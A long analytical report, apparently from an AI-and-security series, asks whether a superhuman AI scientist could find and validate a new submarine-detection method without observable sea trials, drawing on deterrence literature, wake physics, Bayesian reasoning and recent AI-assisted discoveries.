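# Could a superhuman scientist find and prove a new way to detect submarines without visible experiments?

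## The claim, and the steps from an idea to a trusted detector

Missile submarines (SSBNs) carry nuclear-armed ballistic missiles and stay hidden at sea, sometimes for months. No other nuclear weapon is as hard to find. Several writers on AI and nuclear strategy suppose that this could change if a superhuman scientist discovered a physical means of detection that nobody has thought of. A superhuman scientist is an AI system, or many copies of one, that outperforms the best human researchers in every science. The state that owned the submarines might learn of the discovery too late to respond if it took only thought and computing power, but would have a chance to notice if it took ships, aircraft and long trials at sea.

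### Why one missed boat matters

Deterrence between nuclear powers depends on second strike, nuclear retaliation by forces that survive an enemy's first attack. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House director for technology and national security, told the podcast 80,000 Hours in March 2026 that a rival could undo it by destroying the whole arsenal, cutting the networks that carry launch orders, or building missile defences that stop the retaliation. To destroy the whole arsenal, the rival would have to find the submarines on patrol, whose locations, unlike those of silos, are not known.

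The United States has 14 missile submarines, and the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Nuclear Modernization Programs* puts eight to ten of them on patrol at any time. Each carries 90 warheads on average, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. An attacker that found nine boats out of ten would still face about 90 warheads from the tenth. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) notes that the attacker may not need to find every boat, since a working missile defence could stop a few surviving missiles. The attacker would therefore need to find nearly all of them, and the exact share depends on its defence and the losses it would accept.

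An attacker who must locate every submarine needs a detector that very rarely misses one. Suppose ten boats are at sea and a detector has a 95 per cent chance of locating each. If the misses are independent, the chance of locating all ten is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60 per cent. At 99 per cent per boat, the chance rises to about 90 per cent, and raising it to 99 per cent requires 99.9 per cent per boat. Real misses would probably cluster, because boats of one class in similar water would tend to escape a detector for the same reason. Clustering makes locating all ten more likely than these figures suggest, but it also means that a failed search would tend to miss several boats at once.

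The attacker also needs to know every submarine's position at the same moment. A submarine moving at only five knots could be anywhere in a circle of about 270 square kilometres an hour after it was last located. Pimpale therefore argues that the attacker must track every submarine in real time and destroy them all within minutes. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a forum essay, adds that an attacker that knows positions only roughly must use warheads to cover wide stretches of ocean, and China, for one, has only about 600 warheads in total.

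### What the proponents claim

The claim is usually made in a sentence or two. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) list a "transparent ocean" among the "superweapons" that might erode mutual assured destruction, the standoff in which each side can destroy the other even after being struck first. They don't explain how it would work. They add that some superweapons can't be foreseen today, which is reasonable but gives a reader nothing to check. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), an academic paper, says about as briefly that AI-based intelligence work may make nuclear submarines much easier to locate.

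In *AI and International Security*, a more developed treatment published by OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) ask the reader to imagine that by 2030 AI speeds up progress in undersea sensing by a factor of ten. The decade to 2040 would then bring a century's worth of advances. The United States plans to build twelve Columbia-class submarines, its next missile boats. Before the last of them was first deployed, undersea sensing would already be fifty years beyond the level that planners could expect at the end of that boat's service life. Pruet and colleagues offer this as an illustration, say they are not predicting timelines, and do not derive the factor of ten. But they call the example "not purely speculative", pointing to work on AI for magnetic detection and to the search for better superconductors.

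They also list, among the open technical questions, whether AI will make significant discoveries "in a datacenter with minimal observability". This part of the claim most needs examining, because submarines and their crews can adapt. In this report, the searching state is the one that seeks the new detector, and the target state is the one that owns the submarines. Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace who appeared with Lalwani on 80,000 Hours, thinks the outcome depends on whether AI progress turns into military advantage faster than the threatened states adapt. A target state that sees no sign of the research has no reason to speed up its adaptation.

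Winter-Levy, who is sceptical overall, also raised the most open-ended form of the idea as a concession. When the interviewer asked for the most compelling story of how AI might find submarines, he began with the possibility that "AI can invent things that we can't anticipate in advance". He then set it aside and discussed methods closer to what navies already do.

The claim is much stronger if we assume that a proposed detection method is easy to check. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), a paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory, states this assumption openly. (Pruet also worked on the OpenAI paper, so the two are not independent.) It describes a class of problems that require deep expertise but whose solutions are easy to check. An AI can attack such a problem with thousands of poor guesses, because a single good one makes up for the rest.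 The paper's examples are the design of shaped charges, number theory for breaking codes, and "new methods for identification of undersea vehicles".

The submarine example looks out of place there. Anyone can check a proposed factorisation with one multiplication, but checking a proposed way of finding submarines eventually requires measurements at sea and a record of where a real submarine was. A computer can easily reject a proposal if the physics is plainly wrong, but it is much less clear that it can confirm a good one.

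### What the sceptics reply

In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, published by the national-security outlet Lawfare, Goldstein and Salib (2025) accept that advanced AI may improve sensors dramatically. They are doubtful about detection at sea, because physics limits how much usable information, such as engine noise, can travel through churning water, and no AI, however intelligent, can recover information that never reaches the sensor. They think the most common mistake in discussions of AI is to underrate it, and the second most common is to posit "arbitrarily powerful, even godlike, AIs" for which nothing is too difficult. They say they are unsure whether AI could nullify deterrence, and add that states that saw the threat coming would harden their arsenals.

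Winter-Levy explains why submarines are hard to detect. Seawater is almost opaque to electromagnetic radiation, so radar, which works well against ships and aircraft, is much less useful against a submerged hull. Only low-frequency sound travels far, and the ocean distorts it on the way. Shipping is making the background louder while engineers make submarines quieter, to the point where nuclear submarines have collided under water. The target state could also jam sensors, or play recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker as a decoy.

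This argument seems strong against the expectation that AI will hear submarines across an ocean. It is weaker against an effect that reaches the sensor by another route, such as a disturbance that rises to the surface, where a satellite can measure it without looking through the water. Pimpale bases part of his case on such surface wakes. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* also mentions mapping wakes by satellite, and it expects AI to push military research years or even centuries ahead. Even so, it gives low credence to the idea that finding and destroying the weapons could by itself defeat deterrence.

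According to the summary of Brookings' *AI below the waterline* (2026), the laws of physics keep the seas far from transparent "for now". The laws themselves won't change, so "for now" presumably refers to how well people can exploit them.

### Three meanings of "new sensing physics"

The claim that an AI could discover new physics for finding submarines can mean any of three things, some much more plausible than others.

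A new way to detect submarines could use a new law of nature, an undiscovered force or interaction that submarines disturb. None of the proponents relies on this. The interaction would have to be strong enough to reveal a hull through deep water, yet weak or unusual enough that no laboratory has detected it so far, which leaves little room for it to exist.

A new way to detect submarines could come from an unnoticed consequence of known laws. A submerged boat pushes water aside, leaves turbulence behind it, sheds waste heat from its reactor, and stirs electrically conductive salt water within the Earth's magnetic field. It can also set off internal waves, which travel inside the sea along layers of different density. The equations for these effects are old, but their implications for a real hull in a real ocean are far from fully worked out, and a superhuman scientist might find a measurable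 change that human physicists have overlooked. Pruet and colleagues seem to have something like this in mind when they write that a clever enough person or AI could find secret tricks in the use of fundamental physics. Their precedent is public-key cryptography, which British intelligence discovered and kept secret for years. This shows that a discovery can stay hidden, but it is a poor precedent for testing one, because a mathematician can check a cipher at a desk.

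Finally, a new way to detect submarines could mean a better instrument for a known effect, as nearly all the concrete proposals do. Pruet and colleagues name quantum magnetometers, which would measure the slight magnetic disturbance caused by a metal hull, and superconductors that work at higher temperatures, which would make very sensitive magnetic sensors easier to deploy. They note that nobody has confirmed a breakthrough in such materials. Pimpale proposes constellations of radar satellites to pick out wakes, laser satellites that he says can find submarines down to 200 metres in clear weather, and underwater drones to follow each submarine once it is found. He thinks cost has always been the obstacle and that cheap AI labour would remove it. His essay describes no trial of these systems against a submarine.

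This distinction determines how much work remains. For a known effect, the searching state can start the engineering from decades of published measurements. For an unnoticed consequence, it has only a calculation. For a new law, it would have no reliable calculation and would need experiments before it could predict anything.

### A lost ring

The terms used in detection are easier to learn from a lost ring than from a submarine. Suppose someone loses a gold ring in beach sand and a friend builds a metal detector to find it.

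Before the search, the friend holds a washer of known size at a known distance from the coil and writes down where the needle goes. This is calibration, which means relating an instrument's readings to known inputs. The needle trembles even over empty sand, because the sand holds iron minerals and the electronics are imperfect. This trembling sets the noise floor, the level of disturbance below which nobody can pick out a signal. A louder buzzer will not help find a ring buried so deep that it moves the needle less than the trembling does.

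Next the friend buries 20 washers at marked spots, marks 100 more spots where there is nothing, and walks the detector over all of them. The marks provide ground truth, which is independent knowledge of where the target was and was not during each measurement. If the detector buzzes over 18 of the 20 washers, its detection probability is about 90 per cent. If it buzzes at three of the 100 empty spots, its false alarm rate is about 3 per cent. Turning up the sensitivity usually raises both.

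The washers are stand-in targets, which replace the real target in a trial. Validation means showing by test that a detector performs as claimed in the conditions where it will be used. In this example, it means testing whether success with washers in dry sand carries over to a ring in wet sand at low tide. At sea, the searching state can use its own submarine or a wreck as a stand-in, but the target state does not disclose where its own submarines are.

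False alarms matter more at sea than on the beach because the sea is so large and the targets are so few. Ten million square miles of ocean, which is less than Winter-Levy's "tens of millions", can be divided into 100,000 cells of 100 square miles each. If that area held ten submarines, a detector with a false alarm rate of 1 per cent per cell would produce about 1,000 false reports in each sweep and at most ten true ones. Cutting the false reports to about one per sweep would require a rate of one in 100,000.

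### The steps

A state searching for submarines must achieve six things to turn an idea into a detector that a government would trust. The radar wake is a useful example, since Pimpale cites research in which satellite radar could detect the wakes of moving submarines under certain conditions.

1. *Candidate effect.* Somebody, or some AI, identifies a physical change that a submarine might cause and a sensor might measure. For the wake, this is a disturbance that reaches the surface and alters its texture.
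2. *Predicted signal.* The scientist works out how large the change should be for a boat of a given size, depth and speed, in given weather, and compares it with everything else that roughens the sea. Many candidates presumably die here.
3. *Instrument.* Engineers build and calibrate a sensor whose noise floor lies below the predicted signal. It has to work where it will serve, which for a satellite means in orbit.
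4. *Field demonstration.* The sensor picks up the effect from a real object at sea, with ground truth to show that the object was there. One success proves that the effect exists and that the instrument can register it.
5. *Validation.* Repeated trials establish the detection probability and the false alarm rate across seasons, depths, speeds and sea states, and for the target state's submarines as well as the stand-ins.
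6. *Confidence to act.* Political leaders come to believe the figures firmly enough to stake their country on them, even though nobody can rehearse a disarming strike. Lalwani asked her audience to imagine telling a president that an AI system knows with complete certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons are, and wondered whether he would simply accept it.

The steps do not always happen in this order. A failed demonstration sends the scientists back to the predicted signal, and a puzzling reading from an old instrument can suggest a candidate effect that nobody was looking for. But the first two steps can at least begin inside a data centre, whereas a new instrument requires buying parts and hiring people, and a field demonstration requires sending something to sea or into orbit. Both of these later steps can leave an observable trace, which is anything about an experiment that another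 state's intelligence services could notice.

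## What reasoning alone can establish

Listing the effects that might reveal a submarine takes no ship or aircraft, and the US Navy was already doing it in the 1950s. In December 1957, Paul Moser of the Naval Air Development Center told a symposium on infrared sensing about a "paper study" of every change a submarine might make to the water around it. The study had listed more than forty by then, according to the transcript of his talk, *Submarine Wake Detection Program* (Moser, 1959).

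### What a paper study could settle

Many of Moser's entries concern heat. A warm hull heats the water, the turbulence behind it decays into more heat, and slow whorls can carry colder water to the surface. Others are electrical, such as the voltage that arises when salt water moves through the Earth's magnetic field. He also listed bubbles, dissolved zinc from the hull plates, waste from the crew and barnacles, and induced radioactivity.

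A superhuman scientist could presumably write a longer list of this kind in seconds. But Moser set aside whether anyone could detect the effects he listed, so the length of his list doesn't show how many would work. He couldn't give the direction of some effects. For example, the wake could be warmer than its surroundings if leaked oil forms a film that slows evaporation, or colder if the boat breaks up a natural film and speeds evaporation.

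Simple physics can eliminate some candidates from a list like this. Suppose a nuclear submarine sheds 100 megawatts of waste heat while moving at five metres per second, and the heat mixes through a wake with a cross-section of 100 square metres. The submarine then warms about 500 cubic metres of water each second by roughly 0.05 degrees. The warmed water rises until it reaches water of the same density. If the sea is 0.1 degrees warmer with each metre towards the surface, the heated water stops after about half a metre. Calculation alone can therefore almost rule out a deep submarine marking the surface by direct heating in layered water. Effects that depend on the water's motion, such as the whorls, need much harder calculations.

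The Navy was making test flights while it was still listing possible methods. In October 1957 Moser's group made three flights over the sea with a radiometer, an instrument that measures heat radiation. It could detect temperature differences of 0.003 degrees. The flights passed over the wakes of ships, surfaced submarines, and submarines running just below the surface with a breathing tube raised. The group found noise from four sources: the electronics, the water surface, the air between the instrument and the sea, and the instrument's optics. Above about 1,500 feet the air seemed to be the main source, and the detector could hardly register the sea.

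Moser found a remedy by calculation. He combined the curve for the radiation that a surface emits with the curve for what the atmosphere lets through, and concluded that the detector should accept only wavelengths from 8 to 13 microns. A better physicist would probably have done this calculation before the first flight. A superhuman scientist could therefore have worked out part of what the Navy learned from the flights by reasoning alone, and saved the Navy some flights.

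The remaining questions were harder, and Moser planned to study them in a steel tank about ten feet long, where his group would drag model submarines through the water under an artificial sky. He wanted to know how wind and humidity affect the surface temperature, whether a wake is continuous or a series of patches, and whether it exists below the surface or only on it. His group had listed more than forty effects but did not yet know the basic shape of the wake it was looking for.

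Five years later, Moser (1963) reported the results of the flights in *Maritime Applications of the Infrared Mapping Systems*. By then the Center had mapped tens of thousands of square miles of ocean. Its best detectors consistently recorded the wakes of submarines with keels as deep as 65 feet, and on a few occasions those of submarines at 130 feet. Moser called the ability to detect boats at moderate depth occasional and "presently unpredictable". The paper study had been right that a submerged boat might mark the surface, but researchers had to fly over real boats to learn how often one did.

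Theory has improved a great deal since then, but researchers at the US Naval Postgraduate School still went to sea in 2015 and 2016 to check their wake models. They towed a rigid cylinder, which left a clear thermal disturbance in the layer where the water's temperature changes fastest. *Hydrodynamically-based Detection of the Surface and Subsurface Wakes* (2019) describes the results as fully consistent with expectations based on the models.

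### How much a better mind can infer

A far better mind than Moser's might have needed fewer flights, but writers on AI disagree about how many fewer. The boldest answer comes from *That Alien Message*, a short story published on 22 May 2008 by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on AI risk. In the story, a civilisation of very clever humans receives a picture of another universe, one bit per second, as stars brighten and dim. After years of study, its physicists reconstruct much of the physics of the senders' world. Yudkowsky argues that humans, including Einstein, use a tiny part of the information in what they observe. He writes that a superintelligence with a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple.

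Kevin Kelly, a technology writer, takes nearly the opposite view in *Thinkism*, an essay on his site The Technium. He uses the word for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. He argues that nobody could come up with a working fusion reactor in a day by thinking about past nuclear experiments, and that even physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Simulations can run faster than the processes they model, he says, but somebody still has to test them against those processes in real time.

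Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, rejects both extremes in *Machines of Loving Grace*. He borrows from economics the idea that more intelligence may not help a research programme that is short of something else, just as more pilots don't help an air force that is short of planes. The programme may lack data, have to wait for slow physical processes, or deal with a chaotic system that nobody can predict far ahead. Laws and institutions may delay it, and the laws of physics may make its goal impossible. Amodei thinks such limits are strict at first but loosen over time, as intelligence finds ways around most of them.

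Yudkowsky's story supports Kelly more than it first appears to. After years of analysis, a whole civilisation still has two theories of the senders' universe, and a second picture, ten years after the first, finally favours one of them. A computational physicist makes a related objection in the essay *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* Two apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of a few trillionths of a newton, while a gentle breeze pushes on them billions of times harder, so no webcam could detect the attraction. To measure the pull between two objects, Henry Cavendish had to build a special balance with a 160-kilogram ball and enclose it to keep out the wind.

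But Yudkowsky claimed only that the superintelligence would be considering general relativity, perhaps ranked below Newton's theory. This is a fairly plausible claim about thinking up hypotheses, while Kelly is mostly talking about finding out which hypothesis is true. How much each task matters here depends on what "new sensing physics" means.

If finding submarines requires a new law of nature, Kelly is right. Amodei expects far more from AI than Kelly does, but he agrees about this case. Amodei's example of missing data is particle physics, where theorists have many theories and too few accelerator results. He doubts that superintelligence would help them drastically, except by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

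Yudkowsky's argument is much stronger for an unnoticed consequence of known laws, because finding one mostly takes thought and computing. Amodei gives a good precedent from biology. Scientists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. Similarly, a submarine's wake may have effects that follow from known laws but that nobody has thought to use for detection.

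Even so, turbulence is chaotic, and Amodei expects a very powerful AI to predict chaotic systems only marginally further ahead than people can. Scientists can often predict how a turbulent flow behaves on average, but a detector has to pick out a particular wake in a particular sea, and simulating enough sea in enough detail takes a great deal of computing.

A superhuman scientist could do much of the design of a better instrument for a known effect by thought, but Kelly's objection applies once somebody has to build and test it. Amodei responds to the complaint that AI cannot produce new data by saying that he expects AI to design experiments and direct them, through robots or by telling people what to do. This seems right about biology, where experiments don't need to be hidden. But it doesn't solve the problem for a state that hopes to work unseen, because the experiments still take place.

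### When the data cannot decide

Probability theory separates thinking of a hypothesis from establishing it. Let A and B be two rival hypotheses and D some data, and write P(A | D) for the probability of A given the data. Then

P(A | D) / P(B | D) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(D | A) / P(D | B)]

The left-hand side is the posterior odds, which measure how strongly a scientist should favour A over B after seeing the data. The right-hand side multiplies the prior odds, which measure how strongly the scientist favoured A beforehand, by the likelihood ratio. This ratio is the probability of the data if A is true divided by their probability if B is true. When both hypotheses predict the data equally well, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change, no matter who does the calculation.

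Newton's theory and general relativity, for instance, predict the same motion for a falling apple, to within a webcam's precision, so no amount of webcam footage of falling apples can favour either theory. The theories differ on how far the Sun bends passing starlight. The angle is less than a thousandth of a degree, and astronomers confirmed Einstein's figure by photographing an eclipse with special equipment.

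Let A be the hypothesis that a submarine 100 metres down leaves a smooth slick on the surface, and B the hypothesis that slicks come only from wind, currents and natural films. Suppose a scientist starts with odds of 1 to 4 for A against B. An archive of satellite images full of slicks hardly changes those odds, because slicks would be common under B too and very few of the images were taken over a submarine.

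Now suppose the navy sends its own boat along a known course and a slick appears above it. If A gives this a 60 per cent chance and B gives it 30 per cent, the likelihood ratio is 2, which doubles the odds on A to 1 to 2. Three such results in total, in independent conditions, would move the odds to 2 to 1 in favour of A. The images may be no sharper than the archive's, but the navy knows where its boat was when they were taken. The Naval Submarine League's *Nonacoustic Means of Submarine Detection* states the engineering requirement that a sensor must measure a disturbance from a distance and also tell it apart from similar natural ones.

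Greater intelligence can still help. A superhuman scientist may start from better prior odds because it sees that one hypothesis follows from known physics while the other needs a coincidence. It may also work out more exactly what each hypothesis predicts. Two hypotheses that seemed to agree might then turn out to differ in some detail, such as the spacing of ripples, and old recordings that contain this detail could be used to tell them apart without a new measurement. Yudkowsky is surely right that human scientists leave a lot of such information unused. But this works only if the hypotheses predict different things and the old recordings are fine enough to show the difference. Yudkowsky himself accepts that a bit carries no information about a quantity it has no correlation with.

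### Choosing a better experiment

A superhuman scientist could also get by with fewer experiments by choosing them well. The usual measure of a good choice is expected information gain, which is the scientist's uncertainty before the experiment minus the average uncertainty after it, with each possible result weighted by its probability. Uncertainty here is entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where each p is the probability of one of the rival hypotheses. It is measured in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.

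Suppose a submarine leaves a mark on the surface only down to a certain depth. Theory has narrowed this depth to eight equally likely values, from 20 to 160 metres in steps of 20, so the uncertainty is 3 bits. In each trial the submarine runs at one depth, and a perfect sensor detects whether it left a mark.

A cautious team starts at 40 metres and goes 20 metres deeper each time until the mark disappears. Its first trial has one chance in eight of ending the search and yields 0.54 bits of information on average. The team needs about 4.4 trials on average. A cleverer team starts at 100 metres, where half the hypotheses predict a mark. Its first trial yields 1 bit on average, and by halving the remaining range each time, the team finishes in three trials.

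Gaining 3 bits takes at least three yes-or-no trials on average, because each trial has an expected gain of at most 1 bit. Yudkowsky states the same bound when he writes that one more bit cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. If the sensor gives the wrong answer one time in ten, the expected gain falls to at most 0.53 bits per trial, and even the best plan needs nearly six trials on average.

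A still better scientist would have the boat dive slowly from 20 to 160 metres while a sensor takes readings. With a perfect sensor, a single run would be enough to answer the question. Needing one outing instead of four or five would make the programme easier to hide. If better theory left only two depths plausible, one yes-or-no trial would also be enough.

Reasoning could replace experiments entirely only if the calculation left one possible answer and was so reliable that nobody wanted to check it. A calculation for a simple hull in a laboratory tank might be that reliable, but wake modelers evidently wanted to check their calculations for the open ocean, since they went out and towed a cylinder.

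### What AI systems have found so far

The clearest evidence on AI-designed sensors comes from gravitational-wave astronomy. LIGO, the American observatory that first detected these ripples in space-time, compares laser beams that travel along two four-kilometre arms. *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (Krenn, Drori and Adhikari, 2023) describes a search for better ways to arrange the lasers and mirrors. Ten optical elements alone allow more than 100 million layouts, too many to try one by one. The researchers therefore built a software template, a grid of mirrors and beam splitters that can imitate many layouts as its settings change. An optimiser then adjusted up to several hundred settings at a time, while a standard simulator scored each design.

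After about 1.5 million hours of processor time, they had more than 50 layouts that outperformed Voyager, a planned successor to the present LIGO detectors, even after they had optimised Voyager's own settings. In their target frequency ranges, the best designs were several times more sensitive, counting quantum noise and laser noise. One of them sends the light around an extra three-kilometre loop. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work*, the team spent months working out why this helped and concluded that it probably exploits principles that Russian physicists had identified decades earlier and nobody had tried. The proponents hope for something fairly similar from submarine physics, a useful consequence of known laws that thousands of specialists had missed.

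But the result depended on earlier measurements. Krenn and colleagues took their figures for laser noise from LIGO's third observing run. Their original search had left out thermal noise, which turned out to be unacceptably high in several simplified designs, so they had to optimise those designs again. When the simulator tested a design at too few frequencies, the optimiser placed narrow resonances at those frequencies, which gave the design an undeservedly high score.

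The work has since appeared in *Physical Review X*, according to the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light's *AI finds new ways to observe the most extreme events*, but nobody appears to have built one of the detectors. Two follow-ups, *Neural surrogates for designing gravitational wave detectors* (2025) and *Co-design of ground-based gravitational wave detector networks* (2026), also test their designs in simulation. Rana Adhikari, one of the three original researchers, gave Quanta Magazine a more modest estimate. He said LIGO would have been 10 or 15 per cent more sensitive all along if its builders had had the AI's ideas.

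A smaller design from Mario Krenn's group has been tested in the laboratory. The group's software proposed a new way to entangle two particles of light that had never interacted, so that they share a single quantum state. The layout was simpler than the established one, and so strange that Krenn was convinced it was wrong. His group then confirmed it mathematically, and in December 2024 a team led by Xiao-Song Ma at Nanjing University built it and found that it worked as intended. Reasoning gave the right answer before anyone ran the experiment, in a field where the theory is extremely accurate and the whole apparatus fits on a table.

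Krenn and colleagues name three conditions for repeating their success elsewhere: an enormous number of possible designs, a reliable and reasonably fast simulator, and a well-defined goal. Designing a magnetic sensor or a radar antenna probably meets all three, but submarine detection as a whole does not, at least for now. Nobody has a fast and reliable simulator for a wake in the open ocean, and the goal is hard to define when the details of the submarine are kept secret by the country that owns it.

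A mathematician or a computer program can check a mathematical proof without a simulator. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) mentions a recent claim by OpenAI researchers to have solved a long-standing mathematical puzzle. A leading mathematician pointed out that he had for some time been using the company's AI to work towards a solution. That affects who deserves the credit, but not whether the proof is correct. For submarine detection, a superhuman scientist could prove a theorem about waves in an idealised sea, but somebody would still have to check that the real sea is close enough to the ideal.

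That article's main subject, a disputed enzyme discovery, is closer to the submarine problem because biologists have to test a computer's findings in a laboratory. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that its Claude model had spotted an unknown enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, about 950 AI agents searched a DNA sequence database for 21 hours. They found more than 200,000 genes for one type of enzyme and picked out 20 for a closer look. One agent noticed short, repeating pieces of DNA beside one of these genes, an arrangement that resembles CRISPR.

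A search of that size can also turn up patterns by chance, so its findings need to be tested in the laboratory. Human scientists ran the early experiments, which suggested that the system might be programmable, as CRISPR is, but they have not established what it does. In Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, called the results interesting but preliminary and said they neither demonstrate gene editing nor explain the mechanism.

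Within days Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his group had been studying the same enzymes for four years. Anthropic said Claude's key contribution was identifying an array of RNA molecules and a protein associated with the enzyme. Mestre told reporters that his group had found these more than a year earlier but had not yet published the finding. The group had also used Claude for three years to write code and draft manuscripts, and he worried that Anthropic had trained later models on that material.

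Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, that its biologists had no access to them, and that it knew of no published description of the system. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* notes that there is no established evidence that the company used Mestre's work. If it did, the episode is poor evidence of independent discovery. Otherwise, the agents took less than a day of searching to reach a finding that specialists had already made but not yet published.

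On either account, the agents worked with sequences that other people had collected from the ocean, the soil and elsewhere. A Russian-language report in The Insider (2026) quotes Mestre as the source for a further claim, that his group had analysed the same data from a 2022 experiment that Anthropic says its AI found by itself. The discovery therefore relied on an experiment that somebody else had already done. A state looking for submarines could avoid a new experiment in the same way only if someone had already recorded the right signal near a submarine, perhaps for another purpose, and knew where the submarine had been.

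## What simulation can replace

If nobody has recorded the right signal near a submarine, a superhuman scientist could try to compute it. The internal-wave wake is a good test of how well this would work, because physicists have an equation for every step between the hull and a radar image. A hull moving through layered water creates internal waves and turbulence. These produce weak currents at the surface, which strengthen the ripples in some places and flatten them in others. The differences appear as bright and dark stripes in the radar image.

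Scientists have also tested most of these equations outdoors. In September 1987, American and British teams used a tug to make internal waves in Loch Linnhe, a sea loch in north-west Scotland, and recorded them by radar from an aircraft. *Synthetic Aperture Radar Imaging of Ship-Generated Internal Waves* (Gasparovic, Thompson and Apel, 1989) gives the equations and a measured example for nearly every step.

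### From the hull to the radar image

Layered water resists vertical movement. If something pushes a parcel of water down, the denser water around it pushes it back, and it bobs around its old depth at the buoyancy frequency

N = √[−(g/ρ) × dρ/dz]

Here g is the acceleration of gravity, ρ is the water's density, and dρ/dz is the change in density with height. The formula comes from theory, but the density profile has to come from measurements or from an ocean forecast that relies on them. The teams at Loch Linnhe, where fresh river water lies over salt water, measured the profile every day. N peaked at about 80 cycles per hour three metres down, so a displaced parcel of water took about 45 seconds to bob up and down once. In the open ocean, one bob usually takes several minutes or more.

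The Froude number shows how strongly the layering affects the flow around a hull:

Fr = U / (N × D)

U is the hull's speed, D is the height of its submerged part, and N is in radians per second. The tug had six metres of hull under water, so at one metre per second its Froude number was about 1.2. At that speed the layers have time to push back as the hull passes, and the hull makes internal waves efficiently. A submarine 12 metres thick, moving at five metres per second through water with an N of ten cycles per hour, has a Froude number of about 24. Its wake starts as ordinary turbulence, and the layering flattens it only after a minute or two, when the submarine is hundreds of metres ahead.

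The hull and the collapsing turbulence both produce internal waves, so a simulation has to include both. It also needs the hull's shape, depth and speed. The searching state knows these for its own boats but must partly guess them for the target state's.

The density profile also determines the shape of the internal waves, through the equation

d²W/dz² + [N²/c² − (2π/Λ)²] × W = 0

where W is the strength of the vertical motion at each depth, c is the wave's speed, Λ is its wavelength, and W is zero at the surface and the seabed. The solution gives the wave's shape but not its height, which depends on how much energy the hull and its turbulence supply. The height can come from a simulation of the wake or from instruments in the water. The Loch Linnhe teams used instruments, which recorded waves with amplitudes of 0.3 to 0.6 metres at a depth of about five metres.

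Water hardly compresses, so water that rises towards the surface has to spread sideways. The surface current can therefore be calculated without a new measurement, using ∂u/∂x = −∂w/∂z, where u is the horizontal velocity and w the vertical one. For the tug's waves, the calculation gave peak currents of only 1.5 to 3 centimetres per second.

Even such weak currents squeeze ripples together in some places and stretch them in others, while the wind keeps restoring them. The wave-action balance describes this contest:

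dA/dt = β × A × (1 − A/A₀)

A is the wave action at a given wavelength, which is the energy of the ripples divided by their frequency. A₀ is its usual value in that wind without a current, and β is the rate at which the wind returns A to A₀. The current changes the ripples' wavelength and path as they travel. Very short ripples recover almost at once, and long waves cross the current too quickly to change much. At Loch Linnhe, waves between five centimetres and five metres long changed most.

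Both A₀ and β depend on measurements, and β is a weak point. In *On the Modelling of Ship Wakes in S-Band SAR Images*, Kamirul, Pappas and colleagues (2024) simulated satellite radar images of surface ships' wakes and called β, the rate at which ripples recover, "poorly known experimentally". They interpolated between values for other radar wavelengths, and used 0.05 per second for winds up to five metres per second and 0.39 for stronger winds. The real rate surely doesn't jump nearly eightfold at that threshold.

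The last step is the radar itself. Synthetic aperture radar, or SAR, combines echoes from many points along an aircraft's or satellite's track into one sharp image. Over the sea it responds mainly to ripples of one wavelength, because of Bragg scattering. Echoes from successive ripples reinforce each other when

ripple wavelength = radar wavelength / (2 sin θ)

where θ is the angle between the beam and the vertical. The Loch Linnhe radar had a wavelength of 5.65 centimetres, and at an angle of 29 degrees it picked out ripples about six centimetres long. Stronger ripples of that length make a brighter image. A fuller calculation, the two-scale model, adds the effect of longer waves that tilt the ripples towards the radar or away from it. It also needs the electrical properties of seawater, but laboratories have already measured these over a wide range of temperatures and radio frequencies.

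### The cost of computing every eddy

The height of the internal waves is probably the hardest of these quantities to compute, because it depends partly on turbulence. The Reynolds number, Re = U × L / ν, compares a flow's momentum with the fluid's stickiness. Here U is the hull's speed, L is its length, and ν is the viscosity of water, about one millionth of a square metre per second. For a hull 150 metres long moving at five metres per second, Re is about 7.5 × 10⁸.

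In the standard estimate, the largest eddies are Re^(3/4), or about 4.5 million, times the size of the smallest, which would be about 0.03 millimetres across. A simulation that resolves the smallest eddies in three dimensions needs Re^(9/4), or about 10²⁰, grid points. Its time steps must shrink in the same proportion, so the full run takes about Re³, or 4 × 10²⁶, point updates. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, since it leaves out constant factors. It understates the work by covering a stretch of water only about as long as the hull, when a wake runs for kilometres, but overstates it by assuming the finest grid even in calm water.

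If each update takes 1,000 arithmetic operations, the whole run takes about 4 × 10²⁹. That is about 800 times the computing xAI used to train Grok 4 in 2025, which the research group Epoch AI estimates at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Its estimate for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, is about 2 × 10²⁵. The computing used in AI training has grown several-fold a year, so the gap might not last. But a single snapshot of the flow, with five numbers at each grid point, would fill about four billion terabytes, and the whole run would cover only one hull at one speed in one density profile. For comparison, *Internal gravity waves in flow past a bluff body* (2024) cites a 2015 simulation of a sphere's wake in layered water at a Reynolds number of 1,000.

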